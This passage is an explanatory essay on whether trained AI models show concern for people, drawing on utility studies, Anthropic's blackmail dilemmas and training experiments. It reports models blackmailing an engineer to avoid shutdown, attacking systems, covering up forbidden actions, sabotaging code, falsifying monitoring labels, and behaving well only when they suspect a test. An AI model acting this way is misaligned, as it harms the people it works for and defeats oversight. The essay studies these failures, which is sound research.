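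These answers are disturbing, but they don't suggest that GPT-4o is indifferent to people. An exchange rate between its own well-being and an American's makes sense only if it puts some value on both. On the weight reading, its answers express concern for most of the people it was asked about, though in very strange proportions. On the refusal reading, an agent that put itself first in this way would still not count as concerned for others, because it would harm people if it gained enough from doing so.

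The answers may also not reveal a model's values. The questions describe observations and ask which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so its answer may depend on what it infers from an observation. Because the only allowed replies are "A" and "B", the model has no way to decline to trade one country's lives against another's. It also gives up nothing by choosing a letter. But Mazeika and colleagues could predict larger models' utilities fairly well from the networks' internal activity, which suggests that the preferences aren't just a product of the answer format.

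### When good behaviour carries over

A model's actions can differ from the preferences it states, so researchers also put models in tempting situations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The Claude 4 models sometimes took the bait, as did models from other companies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average over three kinds of dilemma. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

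| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

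Training on examples of good behaviour helped much less than training on examples that included good reasons. In the training least like the test, the AI advised a person who faced a dilemma instead of facing one itself. The model trained on this advice did best in an audit of many kinds of behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the test made models pass it but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

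Other training worked without using any conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later training on other tasks.

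Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, that researchers already knew how to measure. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

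In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to understand what happens inside its models in order to explain why they misbehave and anticipate how training will affect their alignment. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists further cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs.

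Training can give a model dispositions that extend well beyond its training examples, but nobody can yet predict how far they will extend. A drop from 22 to 1 percent in one set of dilemmas does not rule out much higher rates in other situations.

### Human text and alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. These drives could look harmless during training but have catastrophic effects once an AI became more powerful or faced an unfamiliar situation. They compare this to natural selection, which produced people who like sweet food and sex but often don't want descendants.

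Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed their book, thinks the comparison leaves out an important difference. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn what honesty and harmlessness are from human text, before developers start to shape their behaviour. A model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to become part of its motives. He adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that extends reasonably well to new situations, which he wouldn't have expected if the models' thinking were extremely alien.

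Human text also contains many bad motives, and Kutasov and colleagues found signs that models pick them up. They think Claude 4 treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories, because its earlier safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in one of the dilemmas had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs reduced the misbehavior. These results support Carlsmith's claim that human-like motives are available to a model, though they include bad motives as well as good ones.

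Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that AIs that lied or resisted shutdown in experiments mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. He also complained that people who cite each incident of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard seldom count all the good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

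He still thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that AI motives are strange. He finds some of the reasoning that models write down creepy, and thinks their motives would plausibly look quite alien if we understood them. But he doesn't think an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. He compares it to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make and are often reliable enough to use anyway. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this with AIs smarter than people.

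When judging whether an AI has concern for others, how a motive leads it to treat them matters more than how familiar the motive is. Spite is a familiar motive that leads to harm, while an odd reluctance to damage anything that talks would protect people quite well.

### What good behaviour in tests can show

A model may behave well in a test because it has good values, or because it suspects a test and wants to pass. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that this model got the best results of any recent model on alignment and welfare tests, but he thinks the results mainly show that it is the best test taker. He also reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, told Anthropic's welfare researchers that their assessments couldn't be trusted.

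A clean test record can be much weaker evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere if models often suspect they are being tested. Suppose half of all models always behave well. The other half never misbehave when they suspect a test, but otherwise misbehave in 20 percent of tempting situations. If a model behaves well in 20 tests, and models never suspect tests, the chance that it belongs to the second group falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If models in that group suspect nine tests in ten, the chance falls only to about 40 percent.

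How often models really recognise tests is disputed. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds such tests full time, argues that the most advanced models aren't very good at it. If a model suspects a test just as often during real work, its behaviour in tests may still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but tests are a less reliable guide if the model can tell the two apart.

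Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a partial remedy, but it may be getting less useful. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic is therefore working on methods that examine a network's internal activity directly. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen (2026) instead train a model on invented documents that convince it nobody is effectively overseeing it, then see whether it starts to act on preferences it had been hiding.

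A model may be acting out a character even if it never suspects it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on Claude's constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, though it never misbehaved in the blackmail test and similar dilemmas.

### Trained systems as a sample of possible values

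Language models learn from text by people who mostly want to live, and developers reward them for being helpful. Training therefore doesn't draw values from a symmetric distribution, in which malice would be as common as concern. In the tests described here, it has usually led to behaviour that takes people's interests into account, though some failures have been serious.

But the same methods can move a model's values in other directions. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from about 42 to 80 percent. Training it to match the preferences of a cruel assembly would presumably have made its values crueler. When Kutasov and colleagues told a model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, it misbehaved more. The share of trained systems whose values include concern for others therefore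 depends on which texts and rewards developers choose, and nobody has a rule for counting all the choices they could have made.

Testing more models of the same kind adds less evidence than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. Suppose all 23 of their models had some concern for people, and someone used them to estimate how often training processes in general produce it. With the wide prior from the previous section, the estimate would rise from 1 percent to about 96 percent if each model counted as a separate process. If shared text and similar methods made them all examples of one process, it would rise only to 50.5 percent, the same as after observing one species that was kind. Neither estimate would apply to all possible values, most of which no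 developer will ever try to produce.
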